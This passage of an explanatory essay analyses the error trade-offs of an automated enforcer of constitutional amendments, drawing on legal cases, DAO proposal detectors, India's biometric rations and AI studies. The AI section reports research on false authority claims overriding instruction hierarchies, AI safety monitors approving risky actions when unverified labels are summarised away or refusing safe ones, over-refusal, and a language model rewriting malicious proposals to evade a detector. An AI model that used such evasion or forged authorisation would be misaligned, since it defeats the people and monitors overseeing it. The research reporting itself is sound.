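Suppose an amendment must pass ten independent checks, each of which wrongly fails 2% of genuine amendments. A genuine amendment passes all ten with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the enforcer rejects about 18% of genuine amendments. With 35 such checks, it would reject about half. Engineers who tested each check separately would measure a 2% error rate and might not notice the problem.

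If an amendment must pass ten checks that each reject 2% of genuine amendments, the checks together reject between 2% and 20% of genuine amendments, depending on how often they fail on the same ones. Failures overlap more when they share a cause, such as a flood in the archive. Overlap reduces false rejections, but checks that fail together on genuine amendments may also be easy for a forger to pass together.

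For the same rate of false acceptance, an enforcer rejects fewer genuine amendments if it weighs the evidence as a whole than if it tests each record separately. Suppose the designers want a false acceptance rate of 0.1% with the three independent records from the example above. If each record must pass its own test, they can set each test so that 10% of fakes pass, and one fake in a thousand will pass all three. The enforcer then rejects about 12% of genuine amendments. If it adds up the three scores and applies one cut-off, it can keep the same false acceptance rate and reject about 2%. Separate tests waste information because they treat a record that narrowly fails as worthless and do not let two excellent records make up for it.

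Some strict checks provide little evidence. The Sixteenth Amendment, which allows a federal income tax in the United States, took effect in 1913. In the 1980s a man convicted of failing to file tax returns argued on appeal that it had never become part of the constitution, because the states had not all approved the same text. Easterbrook (1986) wrote the opinion rejecting his argument in *U.S. v. Thomas*. Of the 38 ratifying states that the secretary of state considered in 1913, 37 had sent formal documents, and only four of these repeated Congress's wording exactly. Most of the mistakes were in capitalization, punctuation and spelling, though Illinois had written "remuneration" instead of "enumeration" and Missouri had written "levy" instead of "lay".

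The amendment needed 36 of the 48 states, and an enforcer that required an exact match would have counted four. The rule would also have given little protection against forgery, because honest clerks reproduced the text exactly only about 11% of the time, while a forger would probably copy the official version. An exact match would then have a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that the check would accept a forgery more often than a genuine document.

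In 1913, State Department lawyers listed the mistakes, judged them trivial, noted that earlier amendments had survived worse ones, and advised the secretary that he could declare the amendment adopted. Someone who thinks the states must agree on the literal text, as Easterbrook acknowledged several state courts do, would say the enforcer was right to reject it. On any more forgiving view, the exact-match check would have falsely rejected one of the most consequential amendments.

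### Narrow majorities and the required number of votes

Requiring verification of each state's record is most likely to cause false rejection when an amendment has only just passed. The US Constitution needs 38 of the 50 states to ratify an amendment. Suppose an enforcer counts a ratification only if it can verify the state's record, and each genuine record independently has a 99% chance of passing verification. If exactly 38 states have ratified, all 38 records must pass. The chance of that is about 68%, so the enforcer would reject about 32% of such amendments. If 40 states have ratified, two records can fail without changing the result.

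| States that actually ratified | False rejection if 99% of genuine records pass | False rejection if 95% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 32% | 86% |
| 39 | 6% | 59% |
| 40 | Under 1% | 32% |
| 44 | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |

If the system accepts only 95% of genuine ratification records, an amendment needs ratification by 44 states (88%) before its risk of false rejection drops below 1%. The constitution requires only 38 (76%), so the amendment's supporters would face a higher threshold that no legislature or convention had approved.

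A legislature has the same problem if the enforcer verifies each member's vote separately. In the invented state, a two-thirds majority takes 134 of the 200 legislators. If each genuine vote has a 99% chance of being verified, an amendment that passes by exactly 134 votes has a 74% chance of rejection, while one that passes by 140 has less than one chance in a thousand. So the enforcer could treat two amendments that are equally valid under the constitution very differently because six more legislators supported one of them.

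Narrow results happen often enough to matter. The official proclamation of the Sixteenth Amendment named 36 of the 48 states, exactly the required number, according to the Government Printing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

One remedy is to let a state resubmit a record that fails. If the second attempt also has a 99% chance of passing, whatever caused the first failure, only one genuine record in 10,000 fails both times, and the risk of wrongly rejecting an amendment with exactly 38 ratifications drops from 32% to about 0.4%. A forger also gets a second attempt, which can nearly double the chance that a fake record will pass, but this is still a good trade when that chance is small. The remedy fails if the record no longer exists or the official who holds it does not want to send it.

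### The evidential standard is separate from the required majority

The required majority sets how many states must ratify an amendment, and the standard of evidence sets how certain the enforcer must be that they did. An enforcer could demand near certainty that 38 states ratified, or accept an unconfirmed report that all 50 did. If its designers feared forgery and told it to wait for 45 ratifications instead of 38, they would change the constitution by raising the required majority, even if they only wanted better proof.

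The standard of evidence is easier to separate from the ratification threshold if the enforcer's witnesses are different from the voters. Suppose 50 record offices each follow the whole procedure, keep a complete set of documents, and report to the enforcer whether the required 38 states have ratified. The enforcer accepts the amendment if at least *k* of the *n* = 50 offices confirm ratification. Changing *k* then changes only the standard of evidence.

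Honest offices will not confirm a fake amendment, so a usurper has to corrupt *k* offices to get one accepted. Honest offices will confirm a genuine amendment, so an opponent who wants to block it has to corrupt or silence *n* − *k* + 1 offices, which leaves the enforcer with at most *k* − 1 confirmations.

| Confirmations required, out of 50 | Offices needed to forge an amendment | Offices needed to block a genuine one |
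|---|---|---|
| 26 | 26 | 25 |
| 38 | 38 | 13 |
| 45 | 45 | 6 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to 51, so with each extra confirmation required, a usurper needs one more office and a blocker needs one fewer. Raising the requirement from 38 to 45 increases the number a usurper needs by less than a fifth and cuts the number a blocker needs by more than half. Adding offices can make both forging and blocking harder, as better evidence does in the bell-curve example. With 100 offices and a requirement of 76, a usurper needs 76 and a blocker needs 25.

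Cryptographers know this trade from schemes that split a secret key among several holders. In *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) warn that a higher threshold does not directly mean higher security, because a scheme may strengthen one security property while weakening another. If all three holders of a key must take part, losing one share stops the system, but a scheme that needs any two of the three can continue.

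In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not decrypt the result of its own election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reposts the association's announcement, which called the loss an honest mistake and said that nobody could recover the result. The association decided to hold the election again and require two of the three parts, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025).

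Under the old rule, three dishonest trustees together could read the votes improperly, and one missing key could block the result. Under the new rule, two dishonest trustees are enough to read the votes, and it takes two missing keys to block the result. The association gave up some protection against collusion, even though it had apparently considered collusion much the greater risk, according to heise online's *WTF*. The trustees were decrypting a result rather than confirming one, but the arithmetic is the same. An election in a professional association is also much easier to repeat than a vote on a constitutional amendment.

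American courts often do the opposite and rely on a single source. In the income tax case, Easterbrook applied the "enrolled bill rule", under which a court treats a legislative document as properly adopted if the right officials have authenticated it in the regular form. The rule saved an amendment whose paperwork was full of small errors. The Iowa court that rejected the liquor amendment instead preferred the legislature's journal to the signed copy. An enforcer that followed the enrolled bill rule would be easy to satisfy and just as easy to deceive, since a usurper would need to corrupt only the officials who sign.

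The arithmetic changes when the sources are the states, because some will have ratified and others will not. If 37 states have ratified and the constitution requires 38, a usurper needs to forge only one record. If exactly 38 have ratified, an opponent needs to destroy only one. Close results are therefore the easiest to falsify in either direction. A stricter check on each record makes forgery harder, but it also makes a genuine record easier to discredit.

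All these counts assume that an attacker has to corrupt the offices one at a time. If the 50 offices run the same software, one flaw may let an attacker forge or block all 50 confirmations. Brandão and colleagues similarly note that splitting a key into more shares also gives attackers more targets, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to compromise enough of them. Offices that use different software, answer to different governments and store their records in different ways would justify more confidence than a larger number of identical ones.

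### What an opponent changes

The bell curves assume that the scores of fakes follow a fixed distribution, but a usurper can study the test and prepare evidence to pass it. Suppose a usurper uses some stolen signing keys to raise the typical score of a fake from 0 to 2. At a cut-off of 3.09, the rate of false acceptance rises from 0.1% to about 14%. At a cut-off of 1.5, it rises from 6.7% to about 69%. The stricter cut-off still gives protection, even though the false acceptance rate the designers originally calculated was far too low.

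A usurper can also choose which kind of forgery to attempt. Neyman and Pearson showed that when a hypothesis has several rivals, the best test against one may not be the best against another. In their diagram, a test that catches most of the results expected under one rival misses most of those expected under the other. Similarly, an enforcer tuned to detect forged signatures might miss real signatures attached to an altered text. When no single test was best, Neyman and Pearson suggested comparing the hypothesis with whichever rival best explained the evidence. An enforcer could likewise compare the possibility that an amendment is genuine with the most plausible forgery rather than an average one. This would make the enforcer harder to deceive, but it would also lower the score of every genuine amendment that a skilled forger could have imitated.

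Opponents of a genuine amendment can also attack it by destroying evidence, which is far more effective against a stricter enforcer. In the bell-curve example, suppose they destroy enough records to reduce the typical score of a genuine amendment from 5 to 3. The false rejection rate then rises from almost nothing to 6.7% with a cut-off of 1.5, and from 3% to 54% with a cut-off of 3.09.

Destroying evidence is often easier than fabricating it. To forge a confirmation from a record office, a usurper needs the office's key and a consistent set of false documents. To prevent one, an opponent may need only a fire, a broken server, or an official who goes on leave and doesn't answer messages. If 45 of the 50 offices must confirm, six such events are enough to block the amendment, and they may look like bad luck. When a key holder reports a lost key, as in the association's election, outsiders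 usually have to trust the explanation, which a dishonest holder could also give.

The people with the strongest motive to block an amendment may also be well placed to do it. A president whose power an amendment would limit also appoints the archivists and pays for the servers that hold the records. The problem is worse if a usurper has already succeeded. Restoring the old constitution would take a new amendment, which would have to meet the same strict standard with records that the usurper now controls. The standard, though meant to prevent usurpation, would then help the usurper stay in power.

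If an enforcer assumes that a genuine amendment always leaves a complete file, it will count a missing record as a sign of forgery, and an opponent can create evidence against the amendment by destroying the record. Designers who expect sabotage should recognise that records also go missing when the amendment is genuine. The likelihood ratio of a missing record is then close to 1, so the enforcer can leave it out of the calculation.

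Leaving a destroyed record out of the calculation does not fully repair the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enforcer requires a combined likelihood ratio of 100 and that three independent records each have a ratio of 5. Ratios for independent evidence multiply, so the three records reach 125 and the amendment passes. If an opponent destroys one, the other two reach only 25 and the amendment fails. A fourth record of the same quality would raise the total to 625 and leave 125 after the loss of any one. An opponent would then have to destroy two records to block the amendment. A usurper could forge three records and claim that the fourth had burned, but that is the same number they would have to forge if only three records had existed. This assumes that the fourth record is as hard to forge as the others and that an intact fourth record counts against a forgery it contradicts.

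## Measured results of tightening automated checks

Nobody has measured how well an AI system judges real constitutional amendments, so the earlier examples use invented error rates. Researchers have measured the effects of tightening automated checks in other settings. The closest are blockchain organisations whose software carries out members' votes, food rationing in India that requires a biometric check, and language models that receive false claims of authority.

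### Rule changes in blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. To change the rules, a member submits a proposal containing a plain-language description and code. The members vote, and if the proposal passes, the software runs the code. No official has to agree, so a DAO already works much like an automated enforcer.

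Because software counts the votes, an attacker is better off deceiving the voters than forging the count. Few members can read code, so the attacker describes one change and attaches the code for another. One proposal to the Fei DAO announced a routine swap of tokens for 94,000 units of a cryptocurrency, but its code would have given the attacker control of one of the organisation's programs. The required majority can therefore approve one text while a different one takes effect. The Iowa judges considered a similar question, whether two legislatures had passed the same liquor amendment.

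In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such mismatches. It copies the blockchain as it stood just after a member submitted the proposal, replays the vote and runs the code on the copy, and lists what the code did. For each action, a language model must quote the passage of the description that discloses it. The researchers compared this detector with a stricter version, in which the passage quoted for a risky action, such as moving funds or changing who controls a program, must give an address or an amount, or name the operation.

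Counting errors requires proposals whose status is already known. The test set was 3,864 proposals that organisations had already carried out, taken from the records of Tally, a website that tracks DAO votes. Two experts independently marked a proposal as mismatched if its code did anything that a reader could not find in the description or infer from it. They agreed on 3,806 proposals. A third expert helped settle the other 58, using transaction histories, community discussions and records of financial losses. The final set contained 893 mismatched and 2,971 matched proposals.

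Recall is the share of mismatched proposals that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged proposals that are mismatched. A missed mismatch corresponds to a false acceptance, and a false alarm corresponds to a false rejection. The counts in the last two rows of this table are approximations calculated from the percentages.

| | Without the stricter rule | With the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
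| Recall | 82.4% | 98.3% |
| Precision | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| Mismatches missed, out of 893 | 157 | 15 |
| False alarms, out of 2,971 matched proposals | 186 | 197 |

The stricter rule worked more like an extra piece of evidence than a higher cut-off. It caught about 140 more mismatches and added only about ten false alarms, a far better trade-off than the cut-off model gave. This is probably because the rule applies only to risky actions and requires details that an honest proposer can easily supply.

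The researchers also compared designs on a smaller sample of 144 labelled proposals, where the stricter rule had a larger downside. It raised recall from 83% to 100% but lowered precision from 83.9% to 79.3%. These percentages fit a sample with 88 mismatched and 56 matched proposals. If so, the rule eliminated all 15 misses but raised false alarms from 14 to 23, or from a quarter of the matched proposals to about two fifths.

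The same sample shows how misleading recall can be on its own. Without the stricter rule, the detector running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, reached 98.9% recall but only 60.8% precision. Given the same count of 88 mismatches, it must have flagged 143 of the 144 proposals, including every matched one, so its scores were about the same as if it had flagged every proposal.

#### The scan of 10,190 proposals

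Cai and colleagues then ran the detector on 10,190 proposals that 358 organisations had carried out, and it flagged 671. Reviewers confirmed 544 of these as mismatched and classed the other 127 as ambiguous. They judged 69 of the 544 clearly malicious, and the organisations concerned have confirmed nine of those. The reviewers attributed the other 475 to carelessness. Some administrators, for instance, wrote almost nothing in the description because they regarded proposals as a log of routine maintenance.

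The number of mismatches the detector missed is unknown, because the reviewers looked only at what it had flagged. If its recall was 98.3%, as on the labelled set, it missed about nine. It also could not replay 1,092 of the proposals, in some cases because their code depended on outside data that was no longer available. If mismatches are as common among those as among the rest, it missed about 65 more.

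The error rates from the labelled set may also not hold for the scan. The labelled set's false-alarm rate would have produced more than 500 false alarms in the scan, but the reviewers found at most 127. The detector evidently performed differently on the two collections, so its recall may have differed too.

Nearly a fifth of the flagged cases were ambiguous, so the scan's precision was anywhere from 81% to 100%, depending on how many of the ambiguous cases were real mismatches. The reviewers could see the code and what it did, but to classify these proposals they would have needed to ask the organisations what they had intended. A stricter rule about descriptions would not reveal their intent. An enforcer deciding alone would have to accept or reject such cases without knowing it, and would probably get some wrong either way.

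The paper's appendix applies the figures of 69 malicious and 475 careless proposals to the 893 mismatches in the labelled set. But those figures add up to 544, the scan's total, which leaves 349 mismatches unexplained. The split between malice and carelessness is therefore less certain than the precision and recall.

If the split is roughly right, an enforcer that rejected every confirmed mismatch would have blocked about seven careless changes for each malicious one. Whether those seven count as false rejections depends on whether an accurate description is a required step, just as the outcome for Pennsylvania's survivors' amendment depended on whether a missed newspaper notice invalidated it. An earlier paper, *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), presents a method that detected all 13 recent governance attacks it was tested on. But only 34% of the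 proposals checked had a description that mentioned the code's actions, and only about a tenth explained the code completely. A rule requiring a complete explanation would have blocked the attacks, but also about nine tenths of the other proposals.

### Identity checks for food rations in Jharkhand

India's public distribution system sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. Dealers can steal grain by recording sales that never took place or by giving people less than their ration. In the state of Jharkhand, the government tried to reduce theft by requiring cardholders to verify their identity against Aadhaar, the national identity database, using biometrics such as fingerprints. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examines the change.

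The study included a randomised trial in 132 administrative areas called blocks. Biometric checks became compulsory in 87 of them, while the others kept the old paper ledgers until May 2017. In early 2017 the researchers measured leakage, the gap between the grain the government had sent to dealers and the grain households said they had received. It was about 20% in the blocks without biometric checks.

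In the trial, the stricter check did not reduce leakage, but it raised the cost of collecting rations and caused more eligible people to go without. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors call this "pain without gain" in a rejoinder in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, having reached the same conclusion in an earlier survey. They argue that impersonation was never the main problem. At most 3% of ration cards were fake, and a fingerprint check cannot stop a dealer from giving a real cardholder 15 kilograms and keeping five. In the previous section's terms, the check had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the fraud that was taking place.

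Leakage did fall from July 2017, when the state began cutting each dealer's supply by the amount of grain that the new records showed as undistributed. The records went back to the start of the biometric system, and the average dealer in the 87 blocks appeared to hold about a month's supply, though many had already disposed of some or all of it. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people in those blocks, or 13% of all beneficiaries, received nothing. The state suspended the policy within four months.

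Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell but that legitimate beneficiaries were substantially harmed, with between 1.5 million and 2 million losing access to their rations at some point during the reforms. Drèze and his co-authors object that the fall was measured by a non-randomised comparison of the months before and after July 2017. They add that it faded within three months, and describe it as a temporary recovery of grain that dealers had stolen earlier. Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their reading, and argue that the policy could have cut leakage without harming households if the state had ignored the old stocks. The critics call this argument speculative. Neither side disputes the result of the trial itself, so the evidence of harm from the stricter check is firmer than the evidence of its eventual benefit.

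In 2017 the state cancelled ration cards that people had not linked to Aadhaar. At different times it gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million, and it listed the removal of "fake" cards among its achievements. The study's survey data showed that most of the unlinked cards belonged to real households, so the state had counted false rejections as frauds caught. An automated enforcer's log could mislead in the same way, because it would list every refused amendment as a forgery, including the genuine ones.

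### Language models and false claims of authority

An enforcer built on a language model would have to decide whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. Developers train current models to rank instructions by the channel they arrive through. The company that provides the model comes first, then the developer of the application, then the user, and finally text the model fetches from elsewhere, such as a web page.

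In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained the company's GPT-5-Mini model to follow this ranking of instructions more reliably. A second model wrote instructions that tried to override a higher-ranking one, and a short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the higher-ranking one. Because a model can do well in such training by refusing everything that looks suspicious, the researchers added tasks with harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusals as failures.

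| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held to the higher-ranking instruction, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Held to it against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Answered harmless requests, on tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Answered harmless requests, on an outside data set | 91% | 90% |

The training made wrongful obedience much rarer without a noticeable rise in wrongful refusal. The model also better resisted attacks that the researchers had kept out of training, including false claims of higher authority. GPT-5-Mini did slightly worse on ordinary conversations, where its answers beat an older OpenAI model's 66% of the time after training, down from 71%. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and the perfect score on harmless requests came from tasks that closely resembled the training.

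Changing a model's instructions is cheaper than retraining it, but the results are less predictable. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 models with increasingly strong warnings not to trust fetched text over the user's own instructions. The average rate at which they followed the user rose from 63.4% to 69.3% and then to 76.2%, but a model's initial score did not predict how much it would improve. These rates do not show whether the warnings also made models wrongly ignore harmless text.

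In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured false acceptance and false rejection in models acting as safety monitors, which approve or refuse actions that other AI systems propose. The test used 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only if someone had authorised them, and 16 safe ones. Each request included a claim of authorisation and a label marking the claim as unverified. In one experiment, two other models first summarised and shortened the request, as they might in an ordinary automated office, and they often dropped the label even though no attacker was involved.

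| Monitor | Risky actions approved, label intact | Risky actions approved, after summaries | Safe actions refused, label intact | Safe actions refused, after summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the label intact, the monitors refused nearly all the risky actions and about half or more of the safe ones. Without it, they approved every safe action and most of the risky ones. The label made the monitors refuse more actions of both kinds but didn't make them better at telling risky actions from safe ones, so it had the same effect as moving the cut-off in the bell-curve example.

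Hu also told the monitors to reject any authorisation that nobody had explicitly verified. Two models then handled unlabelled claims as cautiously as labelled ones, and another became more sensitive to the missing label than before. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe actions even when a note marked the authorisation as verified. Under the original instructions, it had approved 61% of the risky actions with such a note and 60% of those with a bare claim, so the word "verified" made almost no difference. Because the note was only text, a usurper who could write it could also write "verified". Hu therefore recommends that systems store the result of a check separately, in a form that summaries cannot alter.

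A claim of authority can also make a model refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that four small models refused more innocent questions when the user first claimed, without proof, to have an official reason for asking. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. The two studies used different tasks, and most of the models in both were small and far behind the best current systems, so their percentages are a poor guide to how a system deployed by a state would perform. The studies do show that designers cannot assume which way a model will err, or that an instruction that fixes one model will fix another.

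### Who pays for a stricter check

In the blockchain research, Cai and colleagues designed the detector to flag proposals for people to review before the code runs, so a false alarm takes only a little of a reviewer's time. They preferred high recall because a single missed theft can permanently empty a treasury. If the detector blocked proposals on its own, a false alarm would instead burden the members who had voted for the change.

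In Jharkhand, about half of the government's 2017 cut in supplies came out of people's rations, and dealers absorbed the rest. Households without linked cards tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste, and therefore less able to contest a mistake. Before the cut, a dealer could also reduce the harm from an error. Drèze and his co-authors give the example of a widow whose fingerprints the machine cannot read. The dealer used to give her rice anyway, since he was not paying for it, but once the state deducted unrecorded sales from his supply, he had a reason to send her away.

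When a language model wrongly refuses a question, the user can rephrase it or switch to a competitor's product. This gives the developer a commercial reason to count these refusals, and may be partly why OpenAI's researchers built tasks to prevent them.

The supporters of a wrongly rejected amendment would be in a position closer to that of the households in Jharkhand, because they could not take their constitution to another enforcer. But officials in Jharkhand could give way, and complaints from households and dealers led the state to grant exemptions and then suspend the policy. Designers would build an enforcer to withstand such pressure, since a usurper can organise complaints too.

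### Rare events and determined opponents

A measured precision applies only where fakes are about as common as they were in the test. In the labelled blockchain set, 23% of proposals were mismatched. If only 1 in 100 purported amendments were fake, an enforcer with the detector's error rates would catch 98 of the 100 fakes among 10,000 purported amendments, but it would also reject about 650 genuine ones. Only 13% of its rejections would be correct.

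The samples are also too small to establish the very low error rates needed for a constitution. Even if a detector caught all 69 malicious proposals, the result would show only that it misses fewer than about 4%, at 95% confidence. Moreover, the 69 in the scan are ones the detector had already found.

Opponents who respond to the check make the results worse in all three settings. Cai and colleagues had a language model rewrite 84 malicious descriptions to get past the detector. It succeeded in about 20% of attempts when it knew only the published method and about 30% when it had the detector's exact instructions, compared with a miss rate of 1.7% on the labelled set. These figures overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers also counted an attack as defeated if a simulated voter would have noticed the danger. An automated defender that wrote new rules after each round did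 no better on proposals it had not seen. It stopped 66.7% of the attacks made with full knowledge of the detector, compared with 77.8% for the original version.

In Jharkhand, some dealers responded to the supply cuts by stealing more of real cardholders' rations, a theft that the biometric records did not show. OpenAI's trained model still failed in about 12% of the tests in which people adapted their attacks, about twice its average failure rate. A usurper who made ten independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of success, would succeed at least once 72% of the time.

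A usurper would have more money and patience than any of these testers and would need to succeed only once, so the measurements probably understate false acceptance in the case that matters most. They are even less informative about an opponent who wants a genuine amendment refused. The blockchain researchers did not try to make the detector flag honest proposals, and the Jharkhand researchers studied dealers who wanted to steal grain, not to shut people out. Only OpenAI's training included an adversary that disguised harmless requests as forbidden ones, and a wrongful refusal there meant that someone's question went unanswered.

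## How unequal costs set the standard of evidence

Measured error rates show designers what they gain and lose at each cut-off, but not which cut-off to choose. That depends on how much harm each error does. Let *A* be the cost of a false acceptance, *R* the cost of a false rejection, and *p* the probability that an amendment is genuine, once the enforcer has weighed everything it knows. If the enforcer accepts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. If it rejects, the expected cost is *p* × *R*. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

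*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which rearranges to *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the enforcer should accept any amendment that is more likely genuine than fake. If a false acceptance is ten times as harmful as a false rejection, the probability that the amendment is genuine should be at least 10/11, or about 91%. At 100 times, the threshold is about 99%. If a false rejection is three times as harmful as a false acceptance, the threshold drops to 25%, and the enforcer should accept some amendments that are probably fake. Doctors reason the same way. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that a cheap vaccination can make sense for someone with less than a one in a thousand chance of catching the disease.

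The cost of each error is the difference between two outcomes. *A* is how much worse off the country is if the enforcer accepts a fake amendment than if it rejects it, and *R* is how much worse off the country is if the enforcer rejects a genuine amendment than if it accepts it. Only the ratio matters, so multiplying both costs by a thousand does not change the standard of evidence. Kaplow uses this point against judges who cite the high stakes of criminal trials to defend the strict standard there, since a mistaken acquittal has high stakes too. Likewise, the importance of a constitution does not by itself justify a strict standard, and defenders of such a standard have to show that one error is worse than the other.

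### How the base rate moves the bar

To find *p*, the enforcer takes the odds that an amendment is genuine, as estimated before considering the evidence, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. It should therefore accept when the likelihood ratio is above *A* / *R* times the number of fakes per genuine amendment.

Suppose *A* is ten times *R*. If half of purported amendments are genuine, the evidence must be 10 times as probable under a genuine amendment as under a fake. If only 1 in 100 is genuine, there are 99 fakes for each genuine amendment, so the required ratio is 99 × 10 = 990. The false rejection rates below come from the earlier bell-curve model, which uses invented scores.

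| Genuine share of purported amendments | Likelihood ratio required | False rejection, genuine scores around 3 | False rejection, genuine scores around 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 23% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 79% | 13% |

A low base rate can make a set of checks useless. In the earlier example, valid signatures and confirmation from the legislators gave a likelihood ratio of 80, the best result possible. If 1 in 100 purported amendments is genuine, that result leaves odds of 80 to 99, or a probability of about 45%. An enforcer with only those two checks and a 91% bar would reject every amendment it received. Violence is also rare, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that a "high-risk" label from a tool that predicts it often justifies far less confidence than readers may assume.

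Nobody knows what share of the amendments presented to an automated enforcer would be genuine, because no state has used one yet. Outright forgeries of constitutional amendments have been rare, which suggests that the share would be high. But it could be lower than the historical record suggests, because officials used to be hard to fool on this scale, and an enforcer that accepts weak evidence gives people a reason to forge.

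An opponent of reform might also try to manipulate the base rate. Suppose an enforcer expects one skilled forgery for each genuine amendment, and the opponent sends it 98 crude forgeries as well, so that only 1 in 100 messages is genuine. If the enforcer updates only its base rate, the required likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 990, and the next genuine amendment probably fails. The enforcer should also update the likelihood ratio of good evidence. The crude forgeries never come with good evidence, so such evidence is now 99 times rarer among fakes and its likelihood ratio is 99 times higher, which cancels the rise in the required ratio. Designers who estimate the base rate and the likelihood ratio from different collections of fakes would miss the rise in the evidence's likelihood ratio, and would let anyone with access to the channel block an amendment by sending junk.

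### Blackstone's ratio and fixed standards of proof

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Lawyers call this ten-to-one figure the Blackstone ratio, according to *n Guilty Men*. If conviction corresponds to accepting an amendment, and the ratio measures costs, the bar for acceptance is again 91%. That is close to the average of about 90% that US federal judges gave for "beyond a reasonable doubt" in a survey Kaplow cites. They put "clear and convincing evidence", an intermediate standard, at about 75% on average. Courts officially avoid such numbers, and Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that judges decline to define reasonable doubt but readily endorse a precise ratio of errors.

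Blackstone's words describe how many errors of each kind a society should tolerate, which is different from how much each one costs. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that a 91% bar need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. It can produce any ratio, depending on how accurate juries are and how many defendants are guilty. The ratio also varies for the enforcer with genuine scores around 3. With *A* fixed at ten times *R*, it makes about 5 false rejections for each false acceptance when 99 in 100 purported amendments are genuine, about 20 when half are, and about 110 when 1 in 100 is. If a legislature required ten false rejections per false acceptance, engineers would have to move the bar whenever the base rate changed, for no good reason.

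A number from criminal law also may not apply to amendments. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) traces the prominence of the principle behind that number partly to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds no compelling justification for the principle today. A wrongful conviction harms one person whom the state has singled out, while either kind of error about an amendment harms the public.

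Kaplow objects more broadly to fixed burdens of proof. He suspects that civil courts require a probability above 50% largely because no other number stands out, apart from 0% and 100%. A doctor deciding whether to operate considers what surgery would do for a sick patient and to a healthy one. The doctor doesn't just ask whether the patient is more likely ill than not, or follow a rule that leaving ten sick people untreated is better than operating on one healthy person. A constitution that demanded "clear and convincing evidence" for every amendment would similarly ignore differences in the harm that errors would do. A fixed bar of 75% assumes that a false acceptance is always three times as harmful as a false rejection.

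Much of Kaplow's article concerns punishment for past acts, where the best standard depends on how many harmful acts it deters and how many harmless ones it discourages. Accepting an amendment is more like deciding whether to allow something in future, such as a new drug, which he treats separately. For these decisions, he multiplies the number of harmful applications by the probability of seeing the evidence from a harmful one and by the harm that approval would cause, then does the same for harmless applications and their benefits. These quantities correspond to the base rate, the likelihood ratio and the costs. For example, a driving examiner should be much surer that an applicant is safe if the licence covers lorries full of hazardous substances. Kaplow's later *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013) restates various legal rules as likelihood ratio tests, which makes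 it easier to see how far a conventional rule is from the best one.

The formula assumes a fixed supply of amendments, but people respond to the standard. Kaplow shows that demanding stronger proof of crimes can, in some circumstances, lead to more wrongful convictions, because weaker deterrence means more crimes, more investigations and so more innocent suspects. A stricter standard could backfire on an enforcer in a similar way. It discourages forgers, which raises the share of genuine amendments, but it also discourages reformers who doubt that they can prove their case. If reformers give up faster than forgers, that share falls, and designers who recalculate the standard will raise it again.

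### Whether false acceptance is the worse error

The usual reason for setting *A* far above *R* is that a false acceptance can be permanent. The argument has five steps.

1. An amendment can change almost any rule in a constitution, including the amendment procedure and the rules about who commands the army.
2. A usurper who gets one fake amendment accepted can use it to abolish the procedure or take control of it.
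3. From then on, the enforcer will refuse the rightful majority's attempts to reverse the change, and will be correctly applying the text it now holds.
4. A false rejection leaves the procedure intact, so the majority can vote again and send better proof.
5. A false acceptance may therefore last indefinitely, while a false rejection causes only a delay, so the enforcer should demand strong proof.

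An invented example shows how much the difference in duration affects the bar. Suppose both errors do the same harm per year. If a usurpation lasts 50 years and a majority needs two years to vote again, *A* is 25 times *R* and the bar is about 96%. If the usurpation lasts 500 years, the bar is 99.6%.

The first step doesn't hold for every constitution. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (Albert 2022) lists clauses that no amendment may lawfully change, such as the republican form of government in France and presidential term limits in Guatemala. If an enforcer treated the amendment procedure as unamendable too, a forged amendment could achieve less, but a genuine majority could not improve the procedure either.

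The fourth step is the weakest, and the case against a strict standard starts there.

1. An enforcer that nobody can override applies the same test to the second vote as to the first. If the proof failed because an archive burned or a hostile official holds the records, it will fail again.
2. Majorities do not wait, as the supporters of Pennsylvania's abuse survivors' amendment found.
3. A majority that human officials have wrongly refused can persuade them, replace them or outlast them, but it can do none of this to an automated enforcer.
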